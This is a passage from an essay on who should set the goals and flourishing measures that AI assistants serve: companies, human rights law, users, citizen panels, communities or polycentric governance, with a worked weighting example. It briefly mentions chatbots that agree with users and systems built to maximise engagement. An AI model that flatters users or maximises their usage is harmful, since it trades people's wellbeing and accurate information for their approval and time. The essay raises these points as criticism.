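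The companies have consulted the public to some extent. Laukkonen and colleagues describe a project in which about 1,000 Americans helped draft principles for an Anthropic model. The resulting model showed less social bias and did equally well on other tests. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and changed some parts of its Model Spec that respondents disagreed with, but rejected some of their proposals as too risky. In both cases the company chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. In China the state has a much larger role, since the law requires generative AI to reflect "core socialist values".

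Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, want Anthropic to define its ethical terms using human rights law. The minimum standards would then come from a source outside the company that many governments have accepted. Human rights law would not determine how Ana should weigh rent against evenings at home, which is probably an advantage.

### Letting users, citizens and communities choose

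**User opt-in.** If users choose the goals an assistant holds them to, nobody else has to define flourishing for them. Choosing can be easy. *Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026* (Graham and Noble, 2026) tested 46 models and found that scores on ethical questions changed significantly when the question included words such as "according to Christianity". But it concludes that users urgently need to learn how to write such instructions, and somebody still has to choose the default for people who never give any. Graham and Noble find the usual default of listing many views unhelpful and suggest a more principled pluralism.

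A representative panel of citizens has a better claim than a company to choose the weights in a public measure of flourishing. But averaging the members' weights can hide a deep disagreement. Suppose half the panel gives faith a weight of 30 per cent and the other half gives it none. Assistant A scores 80 on faith and 60 on everything else, while assistant B scores 40 and 70. With the average weight of 15 per cent, B leads by 65.5 to 63, although half the panel's own weights would put A ahead by 66 to 61.

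| Weight on faith | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 70 |
| 15% (the average) | 63 | 65.5 |
| 30% | 66 | 61 |

The average weight, which nobody on the panel chose, ranks B first, so half the members get a ranking they would reject. Publishing two rankings would serve everyone better. Laukkonen and colleagues want citizens' assemblies to clarify where people disagree rather than force a consensus. A single ranking is necessary only when an institution must make one decision for everyone, as Ana's hospital would.

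**Community versions.** Skytland and colleagues say that researchers could adapt their method to other moral traditions. Laukkonen and colleagues imagine a market in which parents might buy a "Homeschooling Alignment Package" from an educational charity. Such versions can include details that a general measure has to leave out, but someone has to speak for the community. The philosopher Susan Moller Okin warned in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999) that giving groups special rights can strengthen their most powerful members at the expense of women. If the housekeeper's brother chose the family's assistant, it might praise her service and never mention school. Laukkonen and colleagues rely on people being free to "fork and exit" (copy and change a version, or leave it), but a child, or a woman who can't read the settings, may be unable to do either.

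Laukkonen and colleagues want to spread authority among many bodies, including professional groups, local councils, auditors and private regulators licensed by governments. They borrow this idea, called polycentric governance, from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who showed that people sharing fisheries and irrigation systems can often manage them well under their own rules. One body's mistake about flourishing would then affect fewer people, and other bodies could learn from it.

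The arrangement has three main weaknesses. First, a few companies would still build the models that all these bodies adapt, and the adaptation may be shallow. Laukkonen and colleagues cite evidence that standard training makes models' answers less varied and that users have limited ability to steer them towards other viewpoints. Second, competition could reward the wrong qualities, since about half the people in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment chose the chatbot that agreed with them. Third, regulators that compete for AI companies' business might become lenient.

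Laukkonen and colleagues go too far when they claim that any central attempt to define the good life "inevitably collapses into paternalism or authoritarianism". Bhutan's index is centrally defined, but people can disregard parts of it and still count as happy. Their own proposal also needs some common rules, because they want every version to be safe and leave room for liberty and pluralism. They accept that not all cultures share those values and that there is no "view from nowhere". The most defensible approach is probably to set a few minimums for everyone, such as honesty and the freedom to leave, and let communities and users decide the rest. These minimums would not be neutral, but they would protect the housekeeper from her brother's choices.

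### What happens if nobody measures

Companies will measure something even if nobody measures flourishing. Ruan and colleagues argue that economies optimise what they measure, and that AI systems now mostly pursue engagement, productivity and financial return. Those goals also favour some ways of living over others. A company that maximises hours of use treats an evening with its chatbot as better than an evening with friends. It never had to defend that view to a citizens' panel. VanderWeele and Teubner accept that flourishing metrics will always be imperfect but think using them is better than the status quo.

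Sen came to a similar conclusion about the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. He thought a single number was too crude, but the economist Mahbub ul Haq persuaded him that only a measure "of the same level of vulgarity" as gross national product could compete with it.

This reply rebuts the demand for a perfectly neutral measure, since engagement isn't neutral either, but it doesn't justify every flourishing score. People generally know that a company wants their time and money, so they may be on their guard, whereas a high score for "flourishing" could lead them to trust a product more than the evidence supports. Instead of relying on engagement or a single flourishing total, Ana's hospital could publish separate results for sleep, relationships, finances and autonomy, let the nurses vote on which losses would rule a product out, and allow any nurse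 to arrange her own shifts without an assistant. The hospital would still be judging what makes a good life, but Ana could see its judgements, argue against them and opt out.
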